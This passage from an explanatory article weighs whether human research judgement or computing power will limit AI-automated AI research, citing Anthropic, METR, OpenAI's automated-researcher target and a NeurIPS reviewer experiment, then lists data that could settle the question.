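People could continue to limit the pace of AI research for a long time if research judgement is much harder to automate than coding. Models learn coding partly from tests that show whether a program works. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, so models have fewer examples to learn from.

Anthropic responds that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research and account for little of its progress. Researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if models never acquire good judgement, each researcher could then direct far more work. In a review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it.

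Judgement may also improve quickly. Mythos Preview did 13 percentage points better on the next-step test than a model five months older. If the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use them to train agents on open-ended questions, much as they use tests to train agents on code, and this could improve judgement further. However, Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

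OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less human input. If OpenAI succeeds, human work would no longer limit many projects, but computing power still would. In the invented project, even if an AI did all the coding and made all the decisions instantly, the project would still take four weeks because the experiments would run no faster. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as without AI, unless the AI also needed fewer or smaller experiments.

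For now, judgement seems to be the main human limit on open-ended projects, while computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. The evidence that models' judgement is improving comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests, with Claude as the judge. It is too early to conclude that people will stop being a limit within a year or two, but the two NeurIPS papers are too few to rule this out.

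### What data would settle it?

AI companies could publish much of the data outsiders need. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running models for research. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. If managers expected far more from extra chips than from extra people, replacing people with AI would bring only a modest gain.

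OpenAI could record why people step in during its agents' longer tasks. If they mostly supply a password or a missing fact, giving the agents better access to information could remove much of the delay. If they mostly stop the agents from pursuing bad ideas, the agents' judgement is still the problem, and OpenAI could track how often this happens to see how fast the problem is easing.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If newer agents keep failing for the same reasons even as their engineering improves, that would support the view that people are a lasting limit. A steady rise in the scores experts give would weaken it, especially if the experts didn't know which papers came from AI.

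Companies could also randomly assign older and newer models to research teams. A useful trial would have to count the improvements that end up in a finished model, because teams can write more code and run more experiments without improving the finished model.

The most direct sign of faster progress would be a quicker fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Outsiders can't currently measure this well because companies have published little about the computing power used to train models released since 2024.
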